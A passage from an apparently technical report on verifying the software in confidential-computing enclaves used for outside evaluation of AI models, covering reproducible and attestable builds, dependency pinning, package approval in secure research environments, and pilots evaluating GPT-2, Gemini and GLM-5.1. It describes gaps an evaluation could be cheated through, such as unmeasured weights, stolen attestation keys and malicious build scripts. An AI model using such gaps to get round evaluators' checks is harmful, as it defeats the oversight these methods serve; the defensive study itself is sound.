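A difference this large would be unlikely if the build system were irrelevant (*p* = 0.012), but the groups are very small. One fewer success would lower the top row from 43% to 29%. Teams that choose Nix may also already care more about reproducibility, so switching to Nix might not help another team as much. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) notes that Nix fixes a build's inputs but can't guarantee the same output if the compiler or a build script behaves unpredictably.

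Wilde and colleagues couldn't reproduce 20 deployments unaided, so they asked the developers why and learned the cause in nine cases. Some causes were trivial. For CCF, a Microsoft framework for confidential applications, the missing information was the name of a folder on the build server. The documentation for Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, named Ubuntu 22.04 as the platform, but the release matched only when built on Debian 11 with the original library versions, compiler options and settings. Marblerun's documentation omitted some of its build configuration.

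The other six could still not be reproduced. Two depended on software that was no longer available. Two more, versions of the database MongoDB and the web server Nginx, created a new certificate in every build and stored it in the measured image. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, included a signature made with an undisclosed key. The developers of Ternoa, another blockchain project, said they no longer knew all the dependencies needed to repeat their build.

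Eleven failures remain unexplained because the developers didn't reply. A hash shows that two builds differ, but not why. For one of these projects, Mystikos, Wilde and colleagues recovered the original folder name from the published program and built in a folder of that name, but the result still didn't match. They then found that the output also depended on the build computer's type of file system, but couldn't determine which type the developers had used.

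The rebuild of the TDX version of Secret Network came closer. Its launch measurement and one run-time register matched the published release, but the other three run-time registers didn't. A verifier that checks all five values would still reject the rebuild.

### What developers say about the effort

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects, half in academic posts. Only one called reproducibility a priority in their project, and that project won't publish a release without it. Eight gave it little or no priority. One said companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this".

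Three interviewees estimated the work involved. One said a full-time employee took about five to six weeks to make the build independent of its folder, set up an automatic check and write a script that let users repeat the build. Another put it at 5% to 10% of development effort over the years, with some full months spent on nothing else. The third guessed that it should stay below 30% for a commercial project. These are recollections and guesses, but they suggest a substantial job that a well-staffed developer could take on and a lone researcher might not be able to.

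One interviewee pointed out that outsiders need the source of an urgent security fix to check the new measurement, but attackers can use that source to find the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

Another interviewee considered reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee" for confidential virtual machines, because they contain so much more software than an SGX enclave. But Wilde and colleagues reproduced four SEV-SNP deployments without help, which gives some reason for optimism. These included newer versions of CCF and Secret Network, whose SGX versions had caused trouble. The documentation for both newer versions explains how to repeat the build, so their developers had apparently started to take reproducibility seriously.

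### Is research code a hopeless case?

None of the 31 academic projects in the study was reproducible, but only one had published a reference measurement to compare a rebuild with. The result is therefore better evidence of what academics publish than of how hard their code is to rebuild. Most academic projects for TEEs are prototypes that never have to convince a suspicious verifier. Seven of the 12 interviewees took "reproducible" to mean that other people could repeat the results, its usual meaning in science.

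A researcher who wants to run a probe on a developer's weights has a stronger incentive to let others rebuild the software, since the key service won't release the weights without an approved hash. The researcher could also give the source and the expected measurement to the developer privately. Ternoa is a more worrying precedent than the zero result. Researchers often install one library after another until something works, and six months later they may know as little about their environment as Ternoa's developers did about theirs.

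The researcher's own script is easy to check because a Python script needs no compiling. A measured loader hashes the same file that the developer reads, so after the change from layer 20 to layer 24, the developer can calculate the new hash immediately. If the script is built into the image instead, both sides must produce identical images after each of the twenty edits.

If the script is kept separate, only the operating system, Python and the libraries have to be rebuilt, and they change less often. But if the developer adds a library during an afternoon's work and it contains compiled code, that library has to be rebuilt too. Rebuilding a large numerical library from source can take far longer than the experiment that needs it, and a mistake could leave the developer searching a long time for the cause of a mismatch.

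### Building inside an enclave

Hugenroth and colleagues propose a way to avoid the second build. In an attestable build, the build runs inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the source to the output. The verifier checks the statement instead of repeating the work. For the researcher's new library, the process would go like this:

1. The build service starts a new enclave from a public builder image. Anyone can find out the image's measurement, *b*, in advance.
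2. A small program in the enclave, called the enclave client, starts a sandbox, which is a closed-off area for code that nobody trusts.
3. The sandbox downloads the library's source and build instructions, calculates their hash *s*, and passes it to the enclave client. The client accepts only one such hash, before any of the downloaded code has run.
4. The build runs in the sandbox. It can execute any instructions that the library's authors have written, but it can't reach the client's copy of *s*.
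5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished library, *a*.
6. The client asks the hardware to sign *b*, *s* and *a* together. The signed document is the certificate.
7. The build service publishes the certificate in a transparency log, an append-only public record in which later changes can be detected, and shuts the enclave down.

The developer then checks that the signature is genuine, that *b* belongs to a builder it trusts, that *s* is the hash of the source it has reviewed, and that *a* is the hash of the library file it received. If the output is a complete disk image, the developer can calculate *m* from it and add the value to *R*.

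The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because a malicious build script that ran first could report the hash of harmless source and then compile something else. In this design, the client stores the hash of the real source, including the script, before the script runs. The output hash needs less protection because the developer compares it with the file they already have.

A single certificate can be checked without the log. But if researchers later find a flaw in the hardware or a backdoor in a compiler, the log shows which programs are affected, and notices in it can withdraw their certificates. Hugenroth and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols. Tamarin found no successful attack under their assumptions, which include that the hardware is trustworthy.

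### How it performed

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, and connected to GitHub's widely used build service. To test it on difficult software, Hugenroth and colleagues built five packages that Debian had been unable to make reproducible, including the text editor NeoVim, and two very large projects, the Linux kernel and the compiler Clang. They also built some smaller tools and libraries. None of this software needed changes to its source or build scripts, and connecting a project to the service typically meant changing fewer than ten lines in a configuration file.

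Starting the enclave added 42 seconds on average. Excluding this startup time, building everything one after another took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, an increase of 14%. With gVisor, a hardened sandbox that intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system, it took 2 hours 14 minutes. The paper's introduction gives the overhead with gVisor as up to 68%, but the totals in its evaluation come to 62%.

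Individual programs differed widely from the averages. NeoVim compiled slightly faster in the enclave with the ordinary sandbox than on the server, probably because the enclave keeps its files in memory. With gVisor, the network boot program iPXE took 196 seconds to compile instead of 53. A build service could spare users the 42-second wait by keeping a few enclaves running.

The test included no machine-learning library, but it did succeed with Clang, which is notoriously complicated to build. A library such as PyTorch would probably work too, if the builder image contained the right tools. The speed also looks acceptable for a library that the researcher adds once in an afternoon. Somebody at the developer still has to read the source behind *s*, which the enclave does not make any faster, or trust a person who has read it.

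### Which parties does the verifier have to trust?

A developer who rebuilds an image has to trust only their own computer and build tools, but they need the full source, a predictable build and enough computing power. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) calls these requirements strong assumptions. It explores cryptographic proofs that a particular compiler produced a particular program, which would avoid both the rebuild and the special hardware. Hugenroth and colleagues describe the cryptography behind such proofs as heavy and slow.

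Few users will rebuild the software themselves, so most rely on someone else's result. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people could rebuild it and publish the measurements they obtain. Users would then have to trust at least one of these people and know that they had all worked independently.

| | Reproducible build | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's work | Repeat the build, or find someone who has | Check a signature and compare hashes |
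| The verifier trusts | Its own computer, or at least one honest rebuilder | The hardware's maker, the builder image and the sandbox |
| Unpredictable build steps | Must go | May stay |
| Source code | The rebuilder needs it | Can stay private |
| If the trust proves misplaced | An honest rebuild exposes the difference | The verifier must reject affected certificates |

An attestable build can handle closed source because the certificate contains only the source's hash. *Attestable Audit* (2026) adopts the method for private code that the verifier never receives. An attestable build can also include the signatures that make a reproducible build difficult.

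In exchange, the verifier has to trust the hardware. For the prototype, that means trusting Amazon, which makes the enclave hardware and runs the cloud. Arko and Asad's Kettle, an open-source build system from the company Confidential.ai, uses SEV-SNP and TDX instead, so the signature traces back to AMD or Intel. But the TEE.fail attack described earlier can extract keys from both technologies. Someone with a stolen attestation key could presumably sign a certificate for a build that never happened.

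Hugenroth and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that users can reject certificates from compromised hardware and repeat the builds on newer machines. This works only after people know about the theft. Arko and Asad say Kettle is not meant to withstand invasive physical attacks. A developer would therefore have good reason to run the builder on its own premises, or at least to refuse certificates from a machine in the researcher's office.

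The developer trusts the new library because a known builder made it, but somebody also had to build the builder image, so the developer needs a reason to trust that too. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first builder image reproducible but leave this to future work. Each Kettle release has a reproducible image, so the developer can rebuild that one image, confirm its launch measurement and then accept certificates from it for any number of other programs, which don't have to be reproducible themselves. This seems the most practical combination for research, because the developer does the exacting work of reproducing a build once per Kettle release instead of once per library.

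Kettle doesn't yet run the build in an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad plan to add one, but for now they rely mainly on the virtual machine's isolation from the host. Hugenroth and colleagues consider the sandbox necessary, and they seem to be right for this use, because the developer has to worry about a malicious build script at least as much as about the host. If the script has full rights in the same virtual machine as the program that records the hashes, it might alter the record before the hardware signs it.

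Hugenroth and colleagues suggest a second combination for builds that are already reproducible. Several enclaves run the same build on hardware from different makers, such as AMD, Intel and Arm. If all the outputs match, the developer can accept the result as long as at least one maker is trustworthy, without knowing which. Someone with stolen AMD keys could not pass off a false build, because the Intel machine would produce a different hash.

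Even combined, the two methods can't detect a backdoor in the source. A malicious compiler is almost as hard to catch, because everyone who rebuilds the software with it gets the same backdoor. Hugenroth and colleagues point to projects that build a complete set of tools from a very small starting program, which is easier to inspect. Kettle's releases use tools built from source this way.

Both methods also need a complete list of what goes into the build. Kettle requires a lockfile, which gives the exact version and hash of every library. Hugenroth and colleagues let builds use the internet in their prototype, and consider this safe enough if the build instructions fix their dependencies in the same way. If the instructions ask for the newest version of a library instead, the source hash *s* doesn't cover what the build downloads. Builds on Monday and Thursday could then get genuine certificates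 with the same *s* but different outputs, and the developer would have reviewed only the instruction to download the library.

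## How are libraries fixed, and who approves a new one?

A build on Monday and a build on Thursday can match only if both install the same library files. Dependency pinning means fixing every library a program uses to an exact version, preferably by hash. The researcher's script needs PyTorch, which runs the model and trains the probe. PyTorch needs other packages, including NVIDIA's GPU libraries, and some of those need further packages. The researcher can fix this tree of dependencies more or less strictly:

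| What the researcher fixes | For PyTorch | What can still differ between two builds |
|---|---|---|
| A version | `torch == 2.9.0` | The file chosen for that version, and every other library |
| One file | The version and the file's hash | Every library without a hash |
| The whole tree | A lock file with a hash for every package | Anything outside the Python packages |
| The whole tree, built from source | Source code and build tools for every package | The compiled output, if a build isn't reproducible |

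### From a version number to a lock file

Specifying a library by version number relies on the package index to send the right file, according to PyPA, the group that maintains Python's installer, pip. The usual index, PyPI, doesn't let publishers change a package without giving it a new version number, but one version can have several files. PyTorch publishes separate builds of the same version for different releases of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, so two honest people who both ask for version 2.9.0 can end up with different images.

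PyPA's *Secure installs* describes a mode that fixes which files pip installs by checking every download against a hash the user recorded beforehand. A hash that PyPI sends with the file doesn't count, because it comes from the same remote source. If the researcher gives a hash for PyTorch, pip also requires one for every package that PyTorch needs, since an attacker could otherwise insert malicious code through a package without one.

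This mode guards against tampering but doesn't guarantee identical images. The researcher may list several hashes for one package so that it installs on different kinds of computer, and pip accepts a file that matches any of them. If pip has already compiled a package from source on the same machine, it can reuse the compiled copy and check only the hash of the original source. A build meant for attestation should therefore allow only one file per package and start with an empty cache.

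Lock-file tools collect the hashes automatically. The command `pip lock torch` works out which packages PyTorch needs and writes them to `pylock.toml`. When the software developer Willison (2026) locked two packages and their dependencies, the file was 519 lines long. The format became a Python standard in April 2025, and pip 26.1 added experimental support for installing from it, according to PyPA's *Announcement*.

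PyPA's *pylock.toml Specification* gives an example where a user requests two packages, numpy and cattrs. The lock file lists three, because cattrs needs attrs. The entry for numpy lists two prebuilt files, one for Windows and one for Linux, each with its web address, size, upload time and hash. An installer on Linux picks the Linux file, downloads it, and checks its size and hash. The installer must not work out the dependencies again or switch to a different file because the index has changed.

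PyPA guarantees the output of `pip lock` only for the Python version and type of computer used to run the command. A researcher with a Mac laptop should therefore run `pip lock` inside a copy of the enclave's image.

Lock files also make new libraries easier to review. If the researcher adds a library, the new lock file may differ from the old one by only a few dozen lines. The standard recommends that tools write entries in a consistent order, which keeps irrelevant changes out of the comparison. The developer can see which packages are new and which have changed version.

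Most of the files listed in a PyTorch lock file are prebuilt, so their hashes don't show what source code they were built from, but an entry can also identify the publisher. In the example, the entry for attrs includes the GitHub repository and the automated workflow that uploaded the file. This is useful evidence of where the file came from, but the developer still has to trust the machine that built it.

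Building the whole tree from source removes that dependence if the researcher also pins the build tools. When pip compiles a package, it installs these tools in a separate temporary environment. Since version 26.2, the constraints file for ordinary packages no longer applies there, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), so the user has to supply another one for the build tools. A researcher who overlooked this could pin every library and still compile it with whichever build tool was newest that day. For a single probe, a complete lock file of prebuilt packages seems a reasonable standard. Building from source makes more sense for a base image that many projects share.

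### Docker and Nix

A Python lock file doesn't cover Python itself, the compiler or the operating system's libraries. Researchers often install these with a Dockerfile, which might contain the commands `apt install python3` and `pip install torch`. Neither command names a version, so "you will just get anything", as a maintainer told Wilde and colleagues in an interview.

The finished Docker image has a fixed hash that stays the same when the image is copied. The researcher can use it to confirm that today's image is the same as yesterday's, but can't count on getting the same hash by rebuilding the image from its Dockerfile. To fix this, the researcher can identify the base image by its hash, take the operating system's packages from a dated snapshot, and install the Python packages from a lock file.

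Nix enforces these precautions. The same maintainer explained that it runs builds in a sandbox and requires a hash for every input, so a build can't download anything undeclared. This strictness probably contributes to the higher reproducibility rates described earlier. It also slows casual experiments, because the researcher has to write a Nix description of a new library before trying it.

Pinning a package doesn't keep its file available. A lock file can record the index a package came from. That helps people look for the file if its address stops working, but they can find it only if somebody kept a copy. A research group that expects to repeat an experiment in two years should store the packages with the lock file.

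### GPU libraries, nightly builds and installation scripts

NVIDIA's closed libraries are easy to pin, because the lock file can contain a hash for each one. Outsiders can't rebuild them, but NVIDIA could offer attestable builds by compiling them inside an enclave and publishing the certificates. Until it does, the developer has to trust NVIDIA about what the files contain. That may be tolerable, since anyone who uses a confidential GPU already trusts NVIDIA's hardware and firmware.

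PyTorch publishes a build of its unfinished code every night, and a researcher may need one of these nightly builds for a feature or correction that hasn't reached a normal release. A hash identifies a nightly build as precisely as it does any other file, but hardly anyone has tested the build and it may not stay online for long. Researchers also use code straight from GitHub. The lock-file standard allows this if the entry gives the exact commit, which identifies one saved state of the source. The installer then has to build the package, and the result may differ between machines.

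By default, pip may build a package from source, which can run arbitrary code from the package during installation. If that happened inside the enclave after the weights had arrived, the code could read them before the researcher had used the library. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip accept only prebuilt packages, which it can install without running a build script. Python still runs the library's code when it runs a script that imports it.

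The developer can install a library from source code, which people can read but which runs during installation, or from compiled files, which install without running but which hardly anyone can read. The best solution is probably to compile the source in a separate builder that never receives the weights, then copy the result into the research image.

### How fast a frozen image ages

The libraries for this kind of research change quickly. PyTorch, vLLM (which serves language models) and Transformers (Hugging Face's collection of model code) each had a feature release in January 2025. By mid-October, PyTorch had had three more, vLLM four and Transformers nine, not counting small corrections. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, often has several small releases a month. By autumn, a researcher using an image from January would have had trouble running any code written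 for the newer versions.

Old library versions also contain flaws that have since become public, and new ones may contain malicious code that nobody has found yet. King's College London, which runs a secure environment for sensitive data, warns project leaders about both dangers of outside libraries in its *Principal Investigator Acknowledgement*.

One defence is a cooldown, a wait before installing a new release that gives other people time to discover whether it is malicious. InfoQ (2026) explains that automated builds can pick up a compromised package within hours, and that the pip option `--uploaded-prior-to=P7D` restricts them to files at least seven days old. In July 2026, GitHub's update service Dependabot began waiting three days by default before proposing a new version, as Willison noted. In the numpy example, the Linux file was about three weeks old when the tool made the lock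 file, so a seven-day wait would have allowed it but a thirty-day wait would not.

Because the same wait also delays security fixes, Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, accept a short wait but warn against a long one. They add that a long wait also makes the environment less useful, since researchers often want new packages early.

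For the probe, a new release of a numerical library seems more dangerous than an old flaw in one. An old flaw is hard for an attacker to reach if the enclave has no internet connection and reads only the researcher's own list of statements. A malicious release runs as soon as the script imports it, with the same access to the weights as the script. Old flaws matter more in software that has to contain the researcher, such as the kernel or a sandbox, because a dishonest researcher could look up a published flaw and write a script to exploit it. The developer should therefore update those parts quickly and can probably leave PyTorch alone for some weeks.

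### Registries in health and government research

Hospitals and statistics offices have dealt with a similar problem for years. They let outside researchers analyse confidential records without taking them away, and the researchers want to use libraries written elsewhere. Many of their secure environments have an approved-package registry, a controlled store from which researchers can install only vetted libraries.

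The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, develops one such system, the Data Safe Haven. The institute's *Built-in technical controls* sets rules according to how sensitive the data is. At Tier 2, researchers can install any package from PyPI or from CRAN, the main collection of packages for the statistical language R. At Tier 3, for more sensitive data, they can install only packages on an agreed allow-list. Neither tier permits outgoing internet connections.

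The packages arrive through a proxy or a mirror. A proxy fetches each package from the public index when a researcher asks for it. A mirror keeps its own copies on two servers. The outer server downloads packages and pushes them to the inner one, which can't open outgoing connections. A mirror is safer than a proxy but slower. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Safe Haven Management design*, the first full copy of PyPI can take two weeks, and a newly approved package becomes available only after the next synchronisation.

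A researcher who wants to add a package to the default allow-list opens a public request on GitHub. The Alan Turing Institute's *Software approval policy* requires answers to questions such as whether the package is the most widely supported one for its purpose, what alternatives exist, and what risks it or its dependencies might bring. If a member of the project team approves the request, the team updates the default list, and the administrators of each running environment choose whether to adopt the change.

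Reviewers don't normally read all of a package's code. Arenas and colleagues suggest judging a package by easily checked signs, such as how many developers and users it has, whether its source code is available and how often it is updated. The Turing's policy covers specific risks, including packages with names similar to popular ones, packages that give users extra permissions, and data uploaded to PyPI to get it into the environment.

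The Alan Turing Institute's *Managing allowlists* includes an example for R that permits three packages a user has requested and their five dependencies. The list names the packages but doesn't specify versions. This keeps the list manageable, but approving a package also approves whatever its publishers release next.

Keeping a list of package versions is hard because each package has many versions, and each version has its own dependencies. RSE TRE Community's *Project discussion* (2022), notes from a meeting of people who run trusted research environments, describes this problem at the Turing. A verifier for a confidential GPU compares hashes, so it needs more than package names. The registry could control which packages may enter, and a lock file could then fix the exact files for each project.

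### How long approval takes

The wait for a new package depends mostly on whether a person has to approve it. Genomics England, which holds the genomes of NHS patients, lets researchers install Python and R packages themselves and bring in more complex tools in containers. Requests for other software have a target of two weeks but can take several, according to its guide *How to request software installation within the Research Environment*. The checks it describes mostly cover licences and whether the software works.

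Researchers can also install packages themselves in the ADRF, an American facility for administrative data. The ADRF mirrors PyPI and CRAN but offers nothing from GitHub, according to Coleridge Initiative's *Adding Additional Packages in R/Python*. The University of Dundee's health data service, HIC, used to approve every R package by hand. It now downloads each one on demand and scans it for malware, which HIC's *How to install an R package from CRAN within the TRE* calls "far faster".

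Other environments offer a large collection of approved packages and take requests for the rest. NHS England takes requests by email, according to NHS Digital's *Installing software packages*, and can't mirror anything directly from GitHub. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Requesting code and packages* (2023) describes a similar collection, with a separate security screening for packages from outside PyPI and CRAN. Neither document gives a turnaround time for requests. OpenSAFELY, an English platform for research on health records, also considers whether a package is relevant to the platform's data.

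Where staff handle every installation, published times run from a few days to more than a week. Genes & Health, a British genetics study whose environment has no access to PyPI, CRAN or GitHub, quotes "a few days to a week". The University of Maryland, Baltimore takes requests until noon on Thursday and makes approved software available the following Monday (*Secure Research Environment Applications & Tools*). A request that just misses the deadline therefore takes eleven days.

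Suppose the researcher in the example decides on a Tuesday afternoon to try a different classifier. Under Baltimore's timetable, the library would arrive the following Monday. At twenty edits a day, the researcher would have made sixty more edits without the library by then, and might have lost interest in the classifier. One comment in the RSE TRE Community's notes was that by the time someone wants to begin work, it is already too late to start checking a package.

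In the meantime, researchers can use what is already installed. Arenas and colleagues recommend including PyTorch from the start because it can be troublesome to set up, and a large starting collection would spare the researcher many requests. The researcher could also write the classifier by hand, since a simple one takes only a few dozen lines of PyTorch. Arenas and colleagues also warn of a "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers copy data to their own devices because the rules seem unreasonable. A researcher can't easily copy weights locked in an enclave, but could move the private test statements to a less secure machine or give up on the outside evaluation.

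Installing a package can interrupt the work even after it has been approved. On one of NHS England's systems, a researcher who replaces a preinstalled library has to restart Python before the new version takes effect. In the probe experiment, the researcher would also have to reload the model.

### The limits of vetting

Vetting can establish that a package comes from its usual publisher, that many people use it, and that its known flaws have been fixed. It is less effective at catching a careful attack on a respected package. In 2024, an attacker hid malicious code in XZ Utils, an open-source package used on Linux servers. Hugenroth and colleagues report that the malicious file was in the archive distributed for packaging but not in the public repository. XZ would probably have passed a test based on its popularity and available source code, and a hash would have shown which archive was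 used but not that it was malicious.

Vetting also can't show what a researcher will do with a harmless package. A script can copy the model into its results using only PyTorch's ordinary functions for reading weights and saving files. RSE TRE Community's *Safety and security of Python and R package import into TREs* (2023) observes that a user who can't import a malicious package can simply write the same code inside the environment. The researcher who writes a classifier by hand to avoid a week's wait bypasses the registry in the same way, though with good intentions.

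Secure data environments can tolerate this because package approval is only one of their controls. At the Turing's Tier 2 and Tier 3, the lead researcher, a representative of the data's owner and an independent referee must all agree before any data leaves. In its approval policy, the Turing considers the risk from outside software low, partly because of such safeguards and partly because it presumes that approved researchers are trustworthy. A developer who lets an unfamiliar researcher work on secret weights may not want to presume that, so copying the registry without the control on outputs would give the developer little protection.

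The people who run these environments discussed whether they could allow every package if output controls were strong enough. They thought someone might smuggle out a small amount of encrypted patient data in an approved file, but probably not thousands of records. By the same reasoning, a small results file could hold only a tiny part of a large model's weights, but it could easily hold the researcher's entire list of true and false statements. Limiting file size would therefore protect the developer much better than the researcher.

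## What have trials on confidential GPUs had to hold fixed?

Hospitals and statistics offices have years of experience letting outsiders run code on secret data. Experience with secret AI models is much more limited, but three trials on confidential GPUs give some idea of what the parties have to fix before they start. In 2024, OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test one of its models with prompts they wanted to keep secret from Google. That year, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, also tested a tool for reading a model's activations inside an enclave.

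| | 2024 pilot | 2026 Gemini evaluations | 2026 interpretability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GLM-5.1 |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100, AMD SEV-SNP | One NVIDIA H100, Intel TDX | Eight NVIDIA H200s |
| What the evaluator could study | Text output | Text output | Activations |
| Real secrets at stake | None | Weights and prompts | None reported |
| Who approved the code | Both parties | Both parties, with part of Google's code unseen | No second party reported |

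### A rehearsal with GPT-2

The 2024 pilot used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with public weights, in place of Anthropic's proprietary models. It used five rows from CAMEL Biology, a public set of questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and each organisation kept its material on its own server until the run.

Each organisation also prepared a mock version of its material, with the same format as the original but invented contents. Trask and colleagues describe the next steps in their 2024 report on the pilot. A researcher wrote the evaluation in Python using the mock versions, and could import any outside package. The researcher then submitted the code with a set of rules about its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. Both organisations read and signed all the code that would run, without seeing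 each other's data. The real material went into the enclave only after that. Only the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down.

The parties therefore used attestation to fix the enclave's own software and signatures to fix the evaluation code. If the researcher had later wanted to change a line of the evaluation code, the enclave's hash could presumably have stayed the same, but both organisations would have had to read and sign the new version.

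Agreeing on this one computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material, running the code and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent nearly all the rest putting the evaluation together and approving it.

It's hard to say how far these figures apply to other work. Everybody was on the same call, so nobody had to wait for a colleague to answer an email, and the code only had to send five questions to a familiar model. Trask and colleagues also planned to judge the pilot by how long each organisation took to get permission to take part, but they report no figure. On the other hand, this was a first attempt, and the participants asked for simpler summaries of the technical guarantees, so a practised team with a better interface might be much faster.

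Beers and Toner (2025) also describe the pilot in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Their account is not fully independent, since OpenMined thanks their research centre at Georgetown University for early funding and support of PySyft. They say the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and data were in the enclave. The figure of 71 seconds is within that limit but far below it, and is probably better because it comes from the people who ran the pilot.

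According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. Neither exposure mattered with public stand-ins, but in a real evaluation the code might reveal the test and the architecture might be a trade secret. Beers and Toner concluded that the basic research problems had been solved and that larger models mainly required engineering. That now looks a little optimistic, since OpenMined's 2026 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledged that the pilot had not achieved the central aim of having two organisations protect their actual secrets.

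### A secret model and secret prompts

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot of double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the evaluator's prompts. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 in Google's own cloud.

Two organisations evaluated it. AVERI, a non-profit institute for auditing AI, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered hazards such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a held-back set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

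In their 2026 paper on these evaluations, Trask and colleagues set out a general procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the machine off but gets no other special rights.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
3. If the two parties' programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark. The other party downloads it and uses it to develop code. For ordinary text prompts, the parties can simply agree on a standard format for requests.
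4. Each party uploads its real code and its private material, and may hide parts of the code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. A separate tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an allow-list.
6. Once both parties have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever of them they chose beforehand.

The main advance on the 2024 pilot, where both sides could read everything, is the option to hide code. The approval process is otherwise much the same, so both parties must still approve each new version of the code, but a new version doesn't need a new image.

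This procedure suits a set of prompts, because the evaluator's secret is mostly text and the same program can run one prompt or a thousand. AVERI's staff also decrypted and judged the answers themselves. If they did this outside the enclave, as seems likely, they could have revised their scoring as often as they liked without asking Google. The researcher with the probe has less freedom, because they need different numbers from inside the model after almost every result.

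### What AVERI had to take on trust

The actual evaluation fell short of the general procedure in several ways, and Trask and colleagues are open about most of them.

The allow-list check assumes that a developer can write the code for running its model entirely with functions from open libraries such as PyTorch. Gemini's code also used Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering for this project. So AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the tool could not check all of the hidden parts. Because that code has to read the prompts in plaintext to answer them, this left AVERI with a risk, which it knew about and accepted.

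AVERI also couldn't rebuild the guest operating system, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine. Google publishes its source and reference values, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody without them can reproduce the image. An undisclosed key also stopped Wilde and colleagues from reproducing one of the TEE deployments described earlier. AVERI therefore knew it had a particular Google release, but had to trust Google and whoever validated the build process about what was in it.

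Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the general procedure, each participant checks the report independently, without relying on a central service. Here AVERI relied on Google to confirm that the machine would hide AVERI's prompts from Google. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and built the guest operating system. Trask and colleagues' argument that a cloud provider would have to collude with a chip manufacturer is weaker here because Google could perhaps have issued a false verdict by itself.

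The launch measurement also didn't cover the weights, a gap that Trask and colleagues don't list. Their paper describes no check that the weights were the same ones Google's customers use. A developer who wanted a good score could supply a more cautious version of the model. Beers and Toner had already suggested that future systems should stop a model's owner from swapping an audited model for an unaudited one.

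The evaluation was still useful, because much of its purpose was to prevent accidents, such as a prompt ending up in a log and later in training data. If an evaluator sends prompts through an ordinary API, the developer receives them in plaintext and has to make sure nobody keeps them. In the enclave, the prompts would have leaked to Google only if Google had deliberately misused its position or made a mistake in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. This protected AVERI better than an ordinary API would have, though it fell well short of protection against a developer determined to cheat.

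An independent verification service, or a cloud run by another company, would take Google out of the verification path. An attestable build can include a secret signing key, so it might help with the guest operating system. Google's private model code seems the hardest problem, since Google would have to rewrite it with open functions or let an outsider read it.

Trask and colleagues conclude that the human work of legal agreements and code review has replaced the enclave's computing overhead as the main bottleneck. This fits the 2024 timings, but they give no timings for the 2026 evaluations, so readers can't tell whether two years of development made approval any faster. They also don't separate the legal work from the review. This matters for research because one legal agreement could cover a whole project, while somebody has to review the code again whenever it changes.

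### Activations from GLM-5.1

The Gemini evaluators saw only the model's text. Pour Demain's test went further into the model and is closer to the experiment with the probe. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post on the website of Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. Tinfoil has an obvious interest in a favourable result, though the post is fairly specific about what happened inside the machine.

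The model was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters and ran across eight H200 GPUs. The tool was vllm-lens, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source add-on to vLLM, a program for serving language models. It attaches hooks to the model, small pieces of Python that copy out the activations as each layer runs. Confidential mode slowed this work by 33% to 38%, mainly because the hooks require the processor to send the GPU its instructions one at a time.

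Pour Demain has proposed a harness that would let an outside evaluator perform four operations without free access to the weights:

| Operation | What the evaluator learns or does |
|---|---|
| Activation capture | Reads the numbers that a layer passes on |
| Representation steering | Changes those numbers and observes the effect on the output |
| Expert-routing analysis | Sees which of the model's specialised parts handle each piece of text |
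| Input gradients | Measures how strongly the output depends on each part of the input |

The test probably covered only some of these. Cooney's documentation for *vLLM-lens* describes how to capture activations and steer the model, but not how to analyse routing or calculate gradients. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes what appears to be the same architecture, describes the underlying confidential computing as ready for use, but the evaluator's interface as a design that still has to be implemented and tested. This seems fair, since the difficult part is deciding what an evaluator may ask for and what may leave the machine.

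### Could the researcher's code change without a new image?

McCann-Sayles and Verma don't say whether researchers could change their code while the enclave was running, but the design of vllm-lens suggests they could change quite a lot. The evaluator sends the model a request with the text and some settings, including a list of the layers whose activations they want. For steering, the request also contains the numbers to add, the layers and positions to add them at, and the steering strength. The enclave handles all of this as data, as it does a prompt.

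Suppose the researcher keeps the probe script on their own computer and uses vllm-lens in the enclave only to run the model. The day's edits would then work out roughly as follows:

| Change | Where the researcher makes it | New image? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 to layer 24 | A setting in the request | No |
| More statements, or a control for their length | The text in the requests | No |
| A different classifier, with a new library | The script outside the enclave | No |
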